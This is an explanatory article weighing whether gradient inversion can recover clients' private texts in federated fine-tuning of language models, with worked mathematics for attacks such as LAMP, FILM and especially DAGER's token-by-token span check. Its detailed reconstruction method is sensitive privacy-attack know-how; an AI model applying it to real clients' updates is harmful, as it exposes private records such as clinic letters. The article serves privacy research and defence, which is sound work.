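# Can gradients of large language models be inverted in federated fine-tuning? Batch size, dimensionality and partial uploads as obstacles

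## What federated fine-tuning sends to the server

Federated fine-tuning lets several organisations or devices adapt one language model together without pooling their texts. A language model is a neural network trained on a large body of text to predict what comes next, and fine-tuning trains it further on a smaller collection for a particular job, such as summarising medical notes or sorting legal files. In the federated version, each participant (a client) trains on its own texts and sends a central server only the resulting change to the model. Gradient inversion is an attempt to reconstruct the texts from that change. Researchers agree that it works on small examples but disagree about whether it still works at the scale and under the conditions of real training.

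McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google proposed federated learning in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016) with phones in mind, since what people type and photograph is both useful for training and private. They argued that an update can never hold more information than the data it is computed from, and will generally hold much less. In a footnote, they acknowledged that if the model's input is a plain list of which words occur, the non-zero entries of the gradient reveal exactly which words the user typed. They expected dense neural networks to be harder to attack, but did not rule attacks out.

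*A Survey on Federated Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Wu, Tian and colleagues, 2025) compares federated fine-tuning with two alternatives. Collecting everyone's texts on one server works well but often conflicts with privacy laws such as the EU's GDPR. If each client trains alone, its texts stay local, but a single client usually has too little data and too narrow a range of it. Models trained this way score up to 7% lower than federated ones on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge.

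### One round of training

Take three clinics that hold 100, 100 and 200 letters. The server sends all three the same model, that is, the same list of weights $w_t$. Each clinic runs its letters through the model and computes a loss, a single number that grows as the predictions get worse. When the task is to predict the next word, the loss is large wherever the model gave a low probability to the word that in fact came next. The clinic then computes the gradient of the loss. The gradient holds one number for every trainable weight, which records how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose a little. The clinic sends the gradient to the server, which averages the three gradients and moves the weights a small step in the opposite direction:

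$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, g_k$$

Here $g_k$ is the gradient from client $k$, $n_k$ is the number of texts used to compute it, $n$ is the total number of texts and $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the step size. The clinic with 200 letters gets a weight of one half. The server sends out the new model, and the next round starts.

This protocol is FedSGD. It needs many rounds, so McMahan and colleagues proposed federated averaging, or FedAvg, in which each client takes several steps before reporting back. In their experiments, this cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100. A client that makes ten passes over 16 texts in batches of four takes 40 steps. It then sends its final weights, or the difference between those and the weights it received. An attacker therefore sees a sum of 40 gradients instead of a single gradient, and the client computed all but the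 first of them at weights that nobody else saw.

Some papers use the names FedAvg and FedSGD loosely. *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning* (Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues, 2026) describes its setting as FedAvg, but each client contributes one raw gradient per round, which makes it FedSGD in the original sense.

### Tokens, width and parameter count

The gradient has the same shape as the model, so the model's parts determine what an attacker gets to look at.

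A language model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It then replaces each token with a vector of $d$ numbers from the embedding table, where $d$ is the model width, which many papers call the hidden dimension. The vectors pass through a stack of transformer layers. Each layer has an attention step, which combines information across tokens, and a feed-forward step, which processes each token's vector separately.

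For attention, the model stacks the token vectors into a matrix $Z$ with $b$ rows and $d$ columns. The token count $b$ is the total number of real tokens in the batch, leaving out the padding that evens up sentence lengths. The model multiplies $Z$ by three weight matrices to get a query, a key and a value for each token:

$$Q = ZW^Q, \qquad K = ZW^K, \qquad V = ZW^V$$

Self-attention compares each token's query with the keys of all tokens, turns the matches into proportions, and mixes the values in those proportions to form the token's new vector. In models that generate text, a mask restricts each token to itself and the tokens before it. The query, key and value weight matrices each have $d \times d$ entries, as do their gradients.

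Papers on gradient inversion use "size" and "dimension" for two easily confused quantities, the width $d$ and the parameter count $N$, which is the number of trainable parameters in the update. Petrov and colleagues developed the attack *DAGER* (2024), a reference point for most later work on text. They tested it on two models in which $d$ and $N$ are far apart, GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019, and LLaMA-2 7B, a mid-sized model that Meta released in 2023.

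| | GPT-2 (smallest version) | LLaMA-2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer layers | 12 | 32 |
| Vocabulary | 50,257 tokens | 32,000 tokens |
| Width $d$ | 768 | 4,096 |
| Entries in one query matrix | 589,824 | 16,777,216 |
| Parameter count $N$ | 124 million | 6.74 billion |

$d$ grows about fivefold and $N$ more than fiftyfold from the smaller model to the larger. The figure of 124 million comes from Hugging Face's *GPT-2* model card. Petrov and colleagues list 137 million. The difference probably comes from the fixed attention masks in the model file, since 12 masks of 1,024 by 1,024 entries add up to 12.6 million untrained numbers.

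An attacker who holds the model and a client's gradient could in principle try every possible text, compute its gradient, and keep the text whose gradient matches. There are $50{,}257^{10}$, or about $10^{47}$, candidates for a sentence of ten GPT-2 tokens, so every practical attack has to avoid this exhaustive search.

### Full and parameter-efficient fine-tuning

In full fine-tuning, the client updates all $N$ parameters and uploads a number for each. For LLaMA-2 7B, at 16 bits per number, each client uploads about 13.5 gigabytes per round. Wu and colleagues cite a 2023 Cisco report in which roughly 30% of edge devices still relied on networks slower than 10 megabits per second. Even at 10 megabits per second, one upload takes about three hours.

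In parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT), clients train a small set of parameters and keep the rest frozen. *Federated Large Language Models* (Jiang, Luo et al., 2025) describes the main variants. With LoRA (low-rank adaptation), the client trains two thin matrices whose product it adds to a frozen weight matrix, and uploads only the thin ones. With adapters, it trains and uploads small modules inserted between frozen layers. Prompt tuning leaves the model unchanged and trains a few extra input vectors. Other schemes train only the bias terms, which are the constants that a layer adds to its output, or give each client one block of the model at a time. In all of these cases, the client may hold the entire model, but the server receives the gradient or weight change for only a small part of it.

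### Three attackers

An honest-but-curious server follows the protocol, but its operator tries to learn the clients' texts from the updates they send. The operator knows the architecture, the tokenizer and the weights sent out at the start of the round, and receives each client's update separately unless secure aggregation (cryptography that shows the server only the sum of the updates) prevents it. The operator does not change the model, the loss or anything on the client's side. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) treats this as the assumption behind most deployed systems. An eavesdropper on an unencrypted connection between a client and the server would be in much the same position.

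The honest-but-curious client is another participant, say one of the clinics. It never receives anyone else's update, but it does receive the global model before and after each round. Shrikanth and colleagues show how little arithmetic it needs. If $c$ clients take part with equal weight, the clinic subtracts the new weights from the old ones and divides by the learning rate, which gives the average gradient $G$. It knows its own contribution $G^{(\text{adv})}$, and removes it:

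$$R = \frac{cG - G^{(\text{adv})}}{c-1}$$

The result $R$ is the average gradient of all the other clients. With ten clients, the clinic sees the gradients from nine others' texts averaged together, with no label showing which client contributed what. The server can compute the same average and usually sees more, so an attack that works from the client's position also works from the server's, but an attack that works from the server's position does not necessarily work from the client's.

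A malicious server can tamper with the model it sends to clients. *Dealing Doubt* (Shi, Kotevska and colleagues, 2024) lists attacks in which the server sends different models to different clients or adds components to the model that isolate one example's gradient from the rest. PEFT gives the server another way to attack, because clients download the frozen model from it and have little choice but to train on top. *MineGrad* (Sami, Sen and Güler, 2026) exploits this with a poisoned pretrained model that causes the client's data to be embedded in the LoRA gradients. The server receives the same kind of update as an honest server would, but the tampering makes the data in it readable. A client that inspects the model or its own gradients may notice the manipulation.

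### What counts as recovering a text

Most papers score a reconstruction with ROUGE, a family of measures from research on automatic summaries. ROUGE-1 measures the overlap of single words between the original and the reconstruction, ROUGE-2 measures the overlap of adjacent word pairs, and ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that appears in both in the same order, with gaps allowed. All three run from 0 to 100.

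Petrov and colleagues give an example where the original sentence is "Sarah devoured the cakes in the kitchen last night" and LAMP, an older attack, returned "Sarah imaginary even kitchen dev devoured cakes last night". Six of the nine words are right, so ROUGE-1 is 67. Only one of the eight pairs of adjacent words matches ("last night"), so ROUGE-2 is 12.5. The longest common subsequence is five words, so ROUGE-L is 56. A reader would learn that Sarah ate cakes, and might guess the rest.

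The gap between ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 can be much wider. When Petrov and colleagues ran TAG, another older attack, on single short sentences with the model BERT, it averaged 78.9 on ROUGE-1 and 10.3 on ROUGE-2, so it recovered most of the words but almost none of their order. The words are often easier to recover. In a model with separate input and output embedding tables, only the tokens that occurred in the batch produce non-zero rows in the gradient of the input table, and an attacker can read them off as an unsorted list.

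Even high scores on all three measures can mislead. "The hospital sued the plaintiff" scores 100 on ROUGE-1 and 75 on ROUGE-2 against "the plaintiff sued the hospital". ROUGE also gives a drug dose or a surname the same weight as "the", although the private content of a record is usually in a few tokens. Exact recovery, the reconstruction of a training sentence token for token, avoids both problems, but it is a strict test, and an attempt that fails it may still leak a diagnosis. Precision, the share of the attacker's output that was in the training data, also matters, because the attacker has no original to compare against and a list of fluent sentences is much less useful if half of them are invented.

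### Why text resists some methods

Images are easier to recover from gradients than text. An attacker can start from random noise, compute the gradient it would produce, and adjust the noise until its gradient matches the client's. Pixels can be adjusted gradually because they can take any value within a range, and a pixel that is slightly off barely affects the image. Tokens are discrete, so there is no token halfway between "benign" and "malignant" for the attacker to try. *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (Zhu, Liu and Han, 2019) therefore adjusts embedding vectors and replaces each finished vector with the nearest entry in the embedding table, which may be the wrong token if the vector is slightly off.

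The discreteness of tokens hinders attacks that approach an answer by gradual optimization, but it helps attacks that search, because the vocabulary is finite. An attacker with a reliable test for whether a token was in the batch can run it on all 50,257 entries in GPT-2's vocabulary, which is how DAGER begins.

Five features of realistic training may still make gradients hard to invert. Large batches add together the gradients of hundreds or thousands of tokens, so no single sentence stands out. With large models, each trial gradient takes a lot of compute, and the attacker has billions of numbers to match. Partial uploads, whether of a few layers or only of LoRA matrices or adapters, leave out most of the gradient. Proxy models avoid exchanging the full model, as in *Gradient Transformer* (2026), where the client tunes a tiny model and the provider converts that update into one for the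 large model. Finally, deployed systems use many local steps per round, secure aggregation and sometimes added noise, which blur or hide whatever gradient is left.

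## The case that scale protects the data

Wang and Li make the sceptical case most firmly in *Data Reconstruction and Protection in Federated Learning for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*. They re-ran the strongest text attack they knew of under more realistic conditions and concluded that federated fine-tuning resists reconstruction well enough to need no dedicated defence for now. Experiments support this view by showing that attacks become less effective as batches grow and texts get longer. A theorem also supports it by showing that an update containing too few numbers cannot uniquely identify the batch that produced it.

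### Gradient matching

Most of the experiments test gradient matching, the usual method for text before search-based attacks such as *DAGER* overtook it. Researchers now use gradient matching mainly as a baseline.

The attacker adjusts a dummy input $x'$ and a dummy label $y'$ until their gradient is as close as possible to the client's gradient $g$. Zhu and colleagues wrote this as

$$\min_{x',\,y'} \left\| \frac{\partial\, \ell(F(x', W),\, y')}{\partial W} - g \right\|^2$$

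where $F$ is the model, $W$ its weights and $\ell$ the loss. For text, $x'$ is a list of embedding vectors. At each step the attacker works out how the distance would change if each coordinate moved a little, and shifts all the coordinates in the direction that reduces it. The weights stay fixed throughout. Because the distance already contains a gradient, each step requires second derivatives.

Zhu and colleagues tested gradient inversion on BERT, a Google language model from 2018, using three sentences from a conference website. After 30 steps, the reconstructed text was close to the original for all three. Each batch held only one sentence, and the model had random weights instead of pretrained ones. Larger batches were harder to invert. The order of the examples in a batch does not affect the gradient, so a batch of eight has 40,320 equally good arrangements, and Zhu and colleagues suspected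 that this kept the optimiser from converging. Updating one example at a time made it converge, but larger batches still took more steps.

TAG, which Deng and colleagues published in 2021, adds a weighted sum of absolute differences to the usual Euclidean distance. The added term is less sensitive to a few very large discrepancies than Euclidean distance is.

*LAMP* (Balunović, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2022) addresses word order. Gradient matching often finds roughly the right tokens in the wrong places and then gets stuck, because no small adjustment of the vectors swaps two words. LAMP therefore alternates between 75 steps of ordinary gradient matching and 200 random rearrangements, such as swapping two tokens or moving a run of them elsewhere. It keeps a rearrangement if it lowers the sum of the gradient distance and a weighted perplexity term. Perplexity measures how unlikely a text is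 under a language model (here GPT-2), so "weather is nice" scores better than "nice weather is" even when their gradients match the client's about equally well.

Much of LAMP's advantage came from its perplexity term, which uses GPT-2 to favor likely English text. Balunović and colleagues tested LAMP on CoLA, a collection of sentences, typically five to nine words long, labeled for grammatical correctness. Removing the perplexity term lowered ROUGE-2 from 51.9 to 26.6, but ROUGE-1 only from 89.6 to 86.7. The gradient alone was enough to recover most of the words, but much less of their order.

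### What happens as batches grow

On BERT, LAMP lost about a quarter of its ROUGE-1 score when Balunović and colleagues went from one CoLA sentence to four. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Data Reconstruction Attacks in Federated Learning*, whose current version dates from October 2026, give scores for batches of up to eight, and for GPT-2 as well as BERT:

| Sentences in the batch | GPT-2, ROUGE-1 | GPT-2, ROUGE-2 | BERT, ROUGE-1 | BERT, ROUGE-2 |
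|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.3 | 43.3 | 89.6 | 51.9 |
| 2 | 26.8 | 11.0 | 77.8 | 31.5 |
| 4 | 13.4 | 3.9 | 66.2 | 21.8 |
| 8 | 8.9 | 1.9 | 52.9 | 13.1 |

With a batch of eight sentences on GPT-2, the attacker recovers fewer than one word in ten and almost no word pairs. Longer texts are even harder to recover. On film reviews of typically 14 to 27 words, LAMP scored 31.4 on ROUGE-1 against GPT-2 with a single review and 6.8 with eight. TAG never scored above 8 on GPT-2, even with one short sentence. The client can also use larger batches without hurting the fine-tuned model, which performed about as well at batch size 8 as at 1 in these tests. A hospital that trains on batches of 16 full-length letters is far outside the range where gradient matching has worked on text.

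Two details of the table weaken the argument that scale protects the data. Some BERT scores match, to the decimal, figures that Balunović and colleagues published in 2022, so the table is probably not a new replication. The BERT and GPT-2 versions in the table are also about the same size, with a width of 768 and 110 to 124 million parameters, so model size cannot explain why GPT-2 resisted inversion so much better.

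Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning*, reached a similar conclusion about images. They judged gradient matching the most practical kind of attack, because it needs neither a malicious server nor extra data, but found its results unsatisfactory. They advise clients to use larger batches and several local steps. They also derive an upper bound on the reconstruction error that depends on the square root of the batch size, so a batch 16 times as large makes that part of the bound four times as large. This is weaker support than it seems, because an upper bound can rise without the error itself rising. The proof also assumes that the matching problem is strongly convex, which implies that it has only one lowest point. The many equally good arrangements of a batch that Zhu and colleagues describe violate this assumption.

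### FILM and the embedding table

*Recovering Private Text in Federated Learning of Language Models* (Gupta, Gao and colleagues, 2022) found gradient matching ineffective for text and very sensitive to its random starting point. The paper's attack, FILM, recovers the list of words in the batch from the gradient of the embedding table. It then uses the shared model to build a sentence from those words, one word at a time, keeping the most likely partial sentences at each step. Finally, it reorders phrases and words to improve a score that combines perplexity with the size of the gradient.

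FILM recovered single sentences almost perfectly and got recognisable sentences out of batches of 128, far larger than any gradient-matching attack on text had managed. But its quality also fell with batch size, because larger batches contain more words, which can be combined in more ways. Gupta and colleagues generated 100 sentences from each batch of 16. About a third of the originals had a match with a ROUGE-L above 25, but only 7% of the generated sentences were that good, and an attacker would not know which ones. One original described a man who died in a plane crash on the way to Bangui in 1959. The reconstruction kept the plane crash but moved it to 2015 and changed the destination.

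FILM also depends on conditions that a client can remove. It works better the longer the model has trained on the clients' texts, because the model starts to memorise them. It also needs the embedding gradient. When Gupta and colleagues froze the embedding table of a pretrained GPT-2, the attacker could no longer extract the word list, while the fine-tuned model's perplexity on new text barely rose, from 11.40 to 11.48. A client that trains only LoRA matrices also leaves the embedding table frozen. *SOMP* (2026), which introduces a newer attack, attributes the narrow range of early attacks to their heavy reliance on outside language models.

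### The Toronto re-evaluation

Wang and Li found an error in the published code for LAMP and several image attacks. During training, most language models use dropout, which sets a random fraction of the values inside the network to zero, typically 10%, to prevent overfitting. The attack code computed the client's gradient with dropout turned off, as it is when someone uses the finished model, so the attacks were tested on cleaner gradients than a real client would send.

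Wang and Li corrected the one or two lines responsible and ran LAMP again on BERT. With dropout at 10%, ROUGE-1 fell from 90 to 80 on a CoLA sentence and from 74 to 33 on a longer sentence from a film review. ROUGE-2 fell to 11 on the CoLA sentence and to zero on the film review sentence. In these results, the attacker left dropout off in the dummy computation, which worked better than turning it on.

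*Uncovering Gradient Inversion Risks in Practical Language Model Training* (2025) describes switched-off dropout as common in earlier attacks and unlike practical federated learning. It also describes how Scheliga and colleagues counter dropout by jointly reconstructing the data and estimating which values dropout removed. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* cites the same work as evidence that dropout is not a reliable defence, though that finding concerns small batches. With large batches, the attacker has many more dropout patterns to estimate.

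Wang and Li also claim that larger models resist inversion better. They recovered much less from the largest GPT-2, which has 1.5 billion parameters, than from BERT. But the two models differ in more than size, and the comparison rests on single example sentences. With dropout off and one sentence in the batch, LAMP recovered nothing of "julie felt hot" from GPT-2, yet scored 92 on ROUGE-1 for "the movie is well done, but slow". Balunović and colleagues ran a cleaner test on 100 sentences with three sizes of BERT. LAMP did slightly better on the large version than on the standard one, with a ROUGE-1 of 92.0 against 89.6 on CoLA and 73.4 against 64.7 on the longer film reviews. It did better still on the smallest version. In this range, a larger model did not make the data safer, though the attack on the large version needed up to 5,000 optimisation steps instead of 2,000.

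Wang and Li's third claim concerns the weight changes that clients send under FedAvg. LAMP recovered "julie felt hot" from BERT perfectly when given the gradient, but produced gibberish when given the weight change, even though the client had taken only one step on that one sentence. It also failed when the client trained only LoRA matrices. The result for the single full-model step is doubtful. A single step of plain gradient descent changes the weights by exactly the gradient times the learning rate, with the sign reversed. Wang and Li assumed an attacker who knows the training settings, so the attacker could divide by the learning rate and run the attack that had just succeeded. Unless the client used a different optimiser, the update still contained the information needed to recover the sentence, and the attack was badly set up. Balunović and colleagues had also tried LAMP on FedAvg,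 with four steps of one sentence each, and got a ROUGE-1 of 66.5, about the same as for a single gradient from four sentences.

The dropout correction is the most solid part of the re-evaluation, and it should lower estimates of what LAMP achieves against a real client. The broader conclusion that federated fine-tuning is inherently robust holds only if no other attack does much better. Wang and Li considered LAMP the strongest text attack and expected their findings to apply to other gradient-matching attacks, since they share the same core, but that reasoning does not extend to attacks that work differently. *TIGER* (2026) argues more generally that the failure of existing attacks in realistic settings may lead people to underestimate the risk.

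### Analytic attacks

The main alternative is to treat the gradient as a set of equations and solve them for the data. Jiang and colleagues call these attacks analysis-based. In their 2025 survey, they write that such attacks are more accurate than gradient matching but suit only smaller models, and that the huge number of parameters makes them harder to use on large language models.

If this were right, it would rule out the most obvious way around LAMP's limits. But Jiang and colleagues give no mechanism, and extra parameters should generally help an attacker who solves equations, because each one adds a number to the gradient without adding to the unknown text. The practical difficulty is handling billions of numbers, but an attack can avoid most of that work by using only a few layers. The same survey describes DAGER, which recovers text exactly from the gradients of only a language model's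 first two attention layers.

### Counting unknowns

The mathematical argument concerns the information available to an attacker, so a better attack could not get around it. One equation cannot determine two unknowns. Suppose someone picks two numbers $a$ and $b$ and reveals only that $10a + b = 47$. The pair could be 4 and 7, 4.01 and 6.9, or any of infinitely many others.

Zhang and colleagues apply this to federated learning. If a batch has $B$ texts with $p$ input coordinates each, the attacker has $Bp$ unknowns. Let $N$ be the number of values in the update. (Zhang and colleagues call this $d$, which here stands for the model width.) The Jacobian of the update has $N$ rows and $Bp$ columns, and each entry is the rate at which one value in the update changes with one input coordinate. Its rank is the number of independent ways in which a small change to the inputs can alter the update.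 If the rank is below $Bp$, batches arbitrarily close to the true one produce exactly the same update, and the attacker cannot tell them apart, however much computing power is available.

The rank can never exceed the number of rows, so it is certain to fall short whenever

$$N < Bp$$

The theorem also requires that the update vary smoothly with the inputs and that the rank stay constant near the true batch. The result holds even if the attacker knows the labels, the starting weights and the random seeds.

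Take 16 texts of 512 tokens each and a model of width 4,096, such as LLaMA-2 7B. Each token contributes one vector of 4,096 coordinates, so the attacker faces

$$16 \times 512 \times 4{,}096 \approx 33.6 \text{ million}$$

unknowns. In full fine-tuning, the update has about 6.7 billion numbers, some 200 times as many, and the theorem does not apply. The client would need a batch of more than 3,200 such texts before the unknowns outnumbered the equations.

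With LoRA the balance tips the other way. Suppose the client adapts two matrices in each of the 32 layers at rank 8. Each adapted matrix needs two thin matrices of 4,096 by 8, so the update contains

$$2 \times 32 \times (2 \times 4{,}096 \times 8) \approx 4.2 \text{ million}$$

numbers, an eighth of the number of unknowns. The unknowns overtake the equations as soon as the batch exceeds 1,024 tokens, which is two texts of this length. The width cancels out of this threshold, because a wider model has more unknowns per token and more LoRA parameters in the same proportion. The rank does matter. At rank 64, the 16 texts would exactly break even.

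This counting argument is the strongest on the sceptical side, and it supports the safety of the kind of fine-tuning that most clients can run. But it does not explain the experiments above. Eight CoLA sentences come to perhaps 100 tokens, or 77,000 unknowns on the smallest GPT-2, against an update of 124 million numbers. LAMP failed there with more than a thousand times as many equations as unknowns, so the argument gives no reason to think the text was missing from the gradient. Zhang and colleagues' own tests also suggest the text was there, since DAGER recovered batches of eight CoLA sentences from GPT-2 perfectly.

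Zhang and colleagues also prove an upper limit on leakage, on a scale from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything). The limit starts at 1 and adds a term that shrinks as the batch grows. It drops below 1 only if the client distorts the gradient enough, for example with noise, so it rules nothing out for an undistorted gradient, whatever the batch size. Zhang and colleagues state that neither theorem shows that actual leakage always falls as batches grow.

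### Tokens are not continuous

The theorem assumes that inputs can take any value in a continuous range, but tokens are discrete. A similar restriction changes the puzzle about $10a + b = 47$. If $a$ and $b$ must be whole digits from 0 to 9, the only solution is 4 and 7, so one equation determines both unknowns. An attacker who found a nearby solution that isn't allowed, such as 4.01 and 6.9, could round it to the nearest digits.

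Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that, for a finite set of tokens, the theorem does not show that reconstruction is ambiguous unless someone finds different token sequences that produce the same update.

In the LoRA example, the update is much larger than the batch when both are measured in bits. Picking one token from a vocabulary of 32,000 takes about 15 bits, so the 8,192 tokens in the 16 texts take about 123,000 bits, or 15 kilobytes. The LoRA update, at 16 bits per number, takes 8.4 megabytes, more than 500 times as much. This is more than enough for every possible batch to have its own update, although it does not prove that each one does. If the texts are still safe, it is because finding them among $32{,}000^{8{,}192}$ possible batches, a number with about 36,900 digits, takes too much computation.

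## The case that gradients still reveal the text

An attacker cannot feasibly search all $32{,}000^{8{,}192}$ possible batches, so *DAGER* tests one token at a time. For each token in the vocabulary, the attacker computes the vector that the model would feed to its first attention layer and checks whether the client's gradient could contain it. Nearly all tokens fail, and a second test puts the remaining tokens in order. The attacker never adjusts a dummy input, computes a trial gradient or uses a language model to judge which sentences are likely, so a surname or a drug dose is as easy to recover as "the".

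### The gradient of a linear layer

The test rests on a property of matrix multiplication. Take the query matrix $W^Q$ of an attention layer and a single token with vector $z$. The layer computes $q = zW^Q$, so entry $j$ of the query is

$$q_j = \sum_i z_i\, W^Q_{ij}$$

If the weight $W^Q_{ij}$ rises slightly, $q_j$ rises by $z_i$ times as much, and no other entry of the query changes. By the chain rule, the effect of the weight on the loss $\mathcal{L}$ is

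$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W^Q_{ij}} = z_i\, \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial q_j}$$

The rest of the network, however deep, affects this gradient only through the factor $\partial \mathcal{L}/\partial q_j$.

A batch has $b$ tokens, and the gradient adds up their contributions. If the token vectors are the rows of $Z$ and the output gradients are the rows of $\partial \mathcal{L}/\partial Q$, the sum is a matrix product:

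$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W^Q} = Z^\top\, \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial Q}$$

The attacker sees the left side but neither factor on the right. Still, each column on the left is a weighted sum of the client's token vectors, with weights the attacker does not know.

With a single input, every column of the weight gradient is a multiple of that input. If the layer also has a bias, dividing a column by the matching entry of the bias gradient gives the input exactly. *SPEAR* (Dimitrov, Baader and colleagues, 2024) uses the matrix form of the gradient to recover up to about 25 images at once, although researchers had assumed that exact recovery was impossible for batches larger than one. *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints* (Bouros and Liavas, 2026) shows that, for a larger batch, dividing by the bias gradient gives a mixture of the inputs whose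 weights add up to one, which narrows down where the inputs can lie.

### Rank and span

The rank of a matrix is the largest number of its columns that are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a linear combination of the others. Since $Z^\top$ has only $b$ columns, the product $Z^\top\, \partial \mathcal{L}/\partial Q$ has rank at most $b$. In one test on GPT-2, Petrov and colleagues used a batch of 32 sentences with 391 tokens in total. At most 391 of the query gradient's 768 columns are therefore independent, so the columns all lie in a subspace that leaves at least 377 dimensions unused.

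Bouros and Liavas note that, without added noise, the rank usually reveals the batch size too. For text, it gives the number of linearly independent token vectors, which can be smaller than $b$ because of repetition. LLaMA models add no position information before the first attention layer, so a word that occurs 30 times in a batch produces the same first-layer vector each time and adds only one to the rank.

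The columns of the gradient always lie in the span of the token vectors, meaning that each column can be built by scaling and adding those vectors. To test candidate tokens, the attacker also needs every token vector to lie in the span of the columns. Petrov and colleagues prove that this holds when $b < d$ and the matrix $\partial \mathcal{L}/\partial Q$ has full rank, which here means rank $b$. Multiplying by such a matrix does not lower the rank, so the gradient has the same rank as $Z$. The span of the columns lies within the span of the token vectors and has the same dimension, so the two are equal.

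The full-rank condition matters because without it, the test can reject tokens that were in the batch. If two tokens had proportional output gradients, the gradient would contain their vectors only in one fixed ratio, and both tokens would fail the test. Petrov and colleagues argue that this is rare in practice, citing the experiments in *SPEAR*. They also changed the loss function and, separately, the activation function, and their attack still scored above 99 on ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2.

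In next-token prediction, the condition fails at the last token of a text. That token has no successor for the model to predict, so its query has no effect on the loss, its output gradient is zero, and its vector never enters the query gradient. Shrikanth and colleagues point out that *DAGER* can therefore return a sentence that lacks only its final token, which scores zero on exact recovery. The missing token is often a full stop. Fine-tuning for classification avoids the problem because the predicted label depends on every token in the text.

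### Why a finite vocabulary matters

Knowing the span does not identify the individual vectors. As Dimitrov and colleagues point out, the attacker can factor the gradient into two thin matrices $L$ and $R$, but for any invertible $b \times b$ matrix $M$, the factors $LM$ and $M^{-1}R$ have the same product. One choice of $M$ gives the client's inputs, but the gradient alone does not show which. For images, *SPEAR* finds it using ReLU, an activation function that sets negative values to zero. In an untrained network, ReLU leaves about half the entries of the output gradient at zero. Wrong choices of $M$ destroy this pattern, so the attacker looks for the factors with the most zeros. The computation required grows exponentially with the batch size.

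With text, the attacker needs no such pattern. At a given position, GPT-2's first attention layer can receive only 50,257 vectors, one for each token, and the attacker can compute all of them from the shared model. These vectors are isolated points in a 768-dimensional space. A true token's vector lies in a 391-dimensional subspace by construction, but a randomly placed point has probability zero of lying there, because the subspace has no volume in the larger space, just as a plane has no volume in a room.

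Trained token vectors are not random, so the zero probability is an idealisation. The attacker also works with rounded numbers, and even a true token rarely lands at a distance of exactly zero. Petrov and colleagues therefore compute a set of perpendicular directions that spans the columns, project each candidate onto it, and measure the length of what is left over:

$$\text{distance}(z) = \left\| z - \text{proj}(z) \right\|$$

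A token passes if the distance is below a threshold set at $10^{-5}$ for the first attention layer and $10^{-3}$ for the second.

### An example in three dimensions

Take a model of width $d = 3$ and a client whose batch has two tokens, with vectors $(1,0,1)$ and $(0,1,1)$. Suppose that their output gradients are $(1,2,1)$ and $(1,-1,2)$. The gradient that the client sends is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 & 2 \\ 2 & 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

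The first column is the sum of the two token vectors, the second column is twice the first token vector minus the second token vector, and the third column is the first token vector plus twice the second. None of the columns is itself a token vector, but in each the third entry is the sum of the other two, so all three columns lie in the plane $x_1 + x_2 - x_3 = 0$.

The attacker now runs through the vocabulary. The vectors $(1,0,1)$ and $(0,1,1)$ satisfy the equation, so their distance from the plane is zero and they pass. For a token with the vector $(1,1,0)$, the left side of the equation is 2, and the distance is

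$$\frac{|1 + 1 - 0|}{\sqrt{1^2 + 1^2 + (-1)^2}} = \frac{2}{\sqrt{3}} \approx 1.155$$

The nearest point in the plane is $(\tfrac13, \tfrac13, \tfrac23)$, which is far from the token's vector, so the attacker rejects the token. The attacker would accept a false token only if its vector happened to lie in the plane, as $(1,1,2)$ does.

Now add a third token to the batch, with the vector $(1,0,0)$. It does not lie in the plane, so the three vectors span the whole space, and every candidate passes. The token $(1,1,0)$, which the attacker rejected a moment ago, is now a combination of the three true ones:

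$$(1,1,0) = -(1,0,1) + (0,1,1) + 2\,(1,0,0)$$

The token limit is $b = d$ independent tokens. At that point, even a token the client never used has distance zero from the span, so the span check can't separate true tokens from false ones, although the gradient still depends on the text.

### From tokens to sentences

In the first stage of *DAGER*, the attacker runs this check against the query gradient of the first attention layer. GPT-2 adds a position vector to each token vector, so the attacker tests every token at every position. This takes about 1.5 million checks for sentences of up to 30 tokens. The attacker gets a list of candidate tokens for each position, and the last position with any candidates gives the length of the longest sentence. LLaMA models encode position only inside the attention step, so the attacker gets a single list for the whole batch.

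The lists can contain false tokens. In the GPT-2 test with 391 tokens, the check cut the candidates for the opening word from about 50,000 to fewer than 300, but the batch had only 32 sentences and so at most 32 correct opening words. Many of the extra candidates were probably words from elsewhere in the batch. If one word occurs at two positions, the span nearly contains the difference between the two position vectors. Adding that difference to any other word in the batch shifts it to a position where it did not occur.

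The second stage removes these and finds the order. The same identity holds for the gradient of the second attention layer's query matrix. The first transformer layer has already mixed information from other tokens into each token's input to this layer, so the vector for "called" after "the surgeon" differs from the one after "the patient".

Suppose a clinic trains on two sentences, "the patient refused surgery" and "the surgeon called twice", with one token per word. The first stage yields "the" for position one, "patient" and "surgeon" for position two, "refused" and "called" for position three, and "surgery" and "twice" for position four. Eight sentences fit these lists. The attacker runs "the patient" through the first transformer layer and finds that the resulting vector lies in the span of the second layer's gradient, so "the patient" is a true beginning. The attacker then tries both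 continuations. "The patient refused" passes, but "the patient called" fails because it gives a vector that the clinic never computed. The attacker drops every sentence that begins that way and keeps extending the beginnings that pass, one token at a time, until no extension passes.

Petrov and colleagues can build sentences this way because GPT-2 and LLaMA are decoders, in which each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. The third token's vector does not depend on the fourth token, so the attacker can confirm the first three tokens before looking at the rest. BERT is an encoder, in which every token attends to the whole sentence. Even the first token's vector depends on the last token, so the attacker has to complete a sentence before testing any of it.

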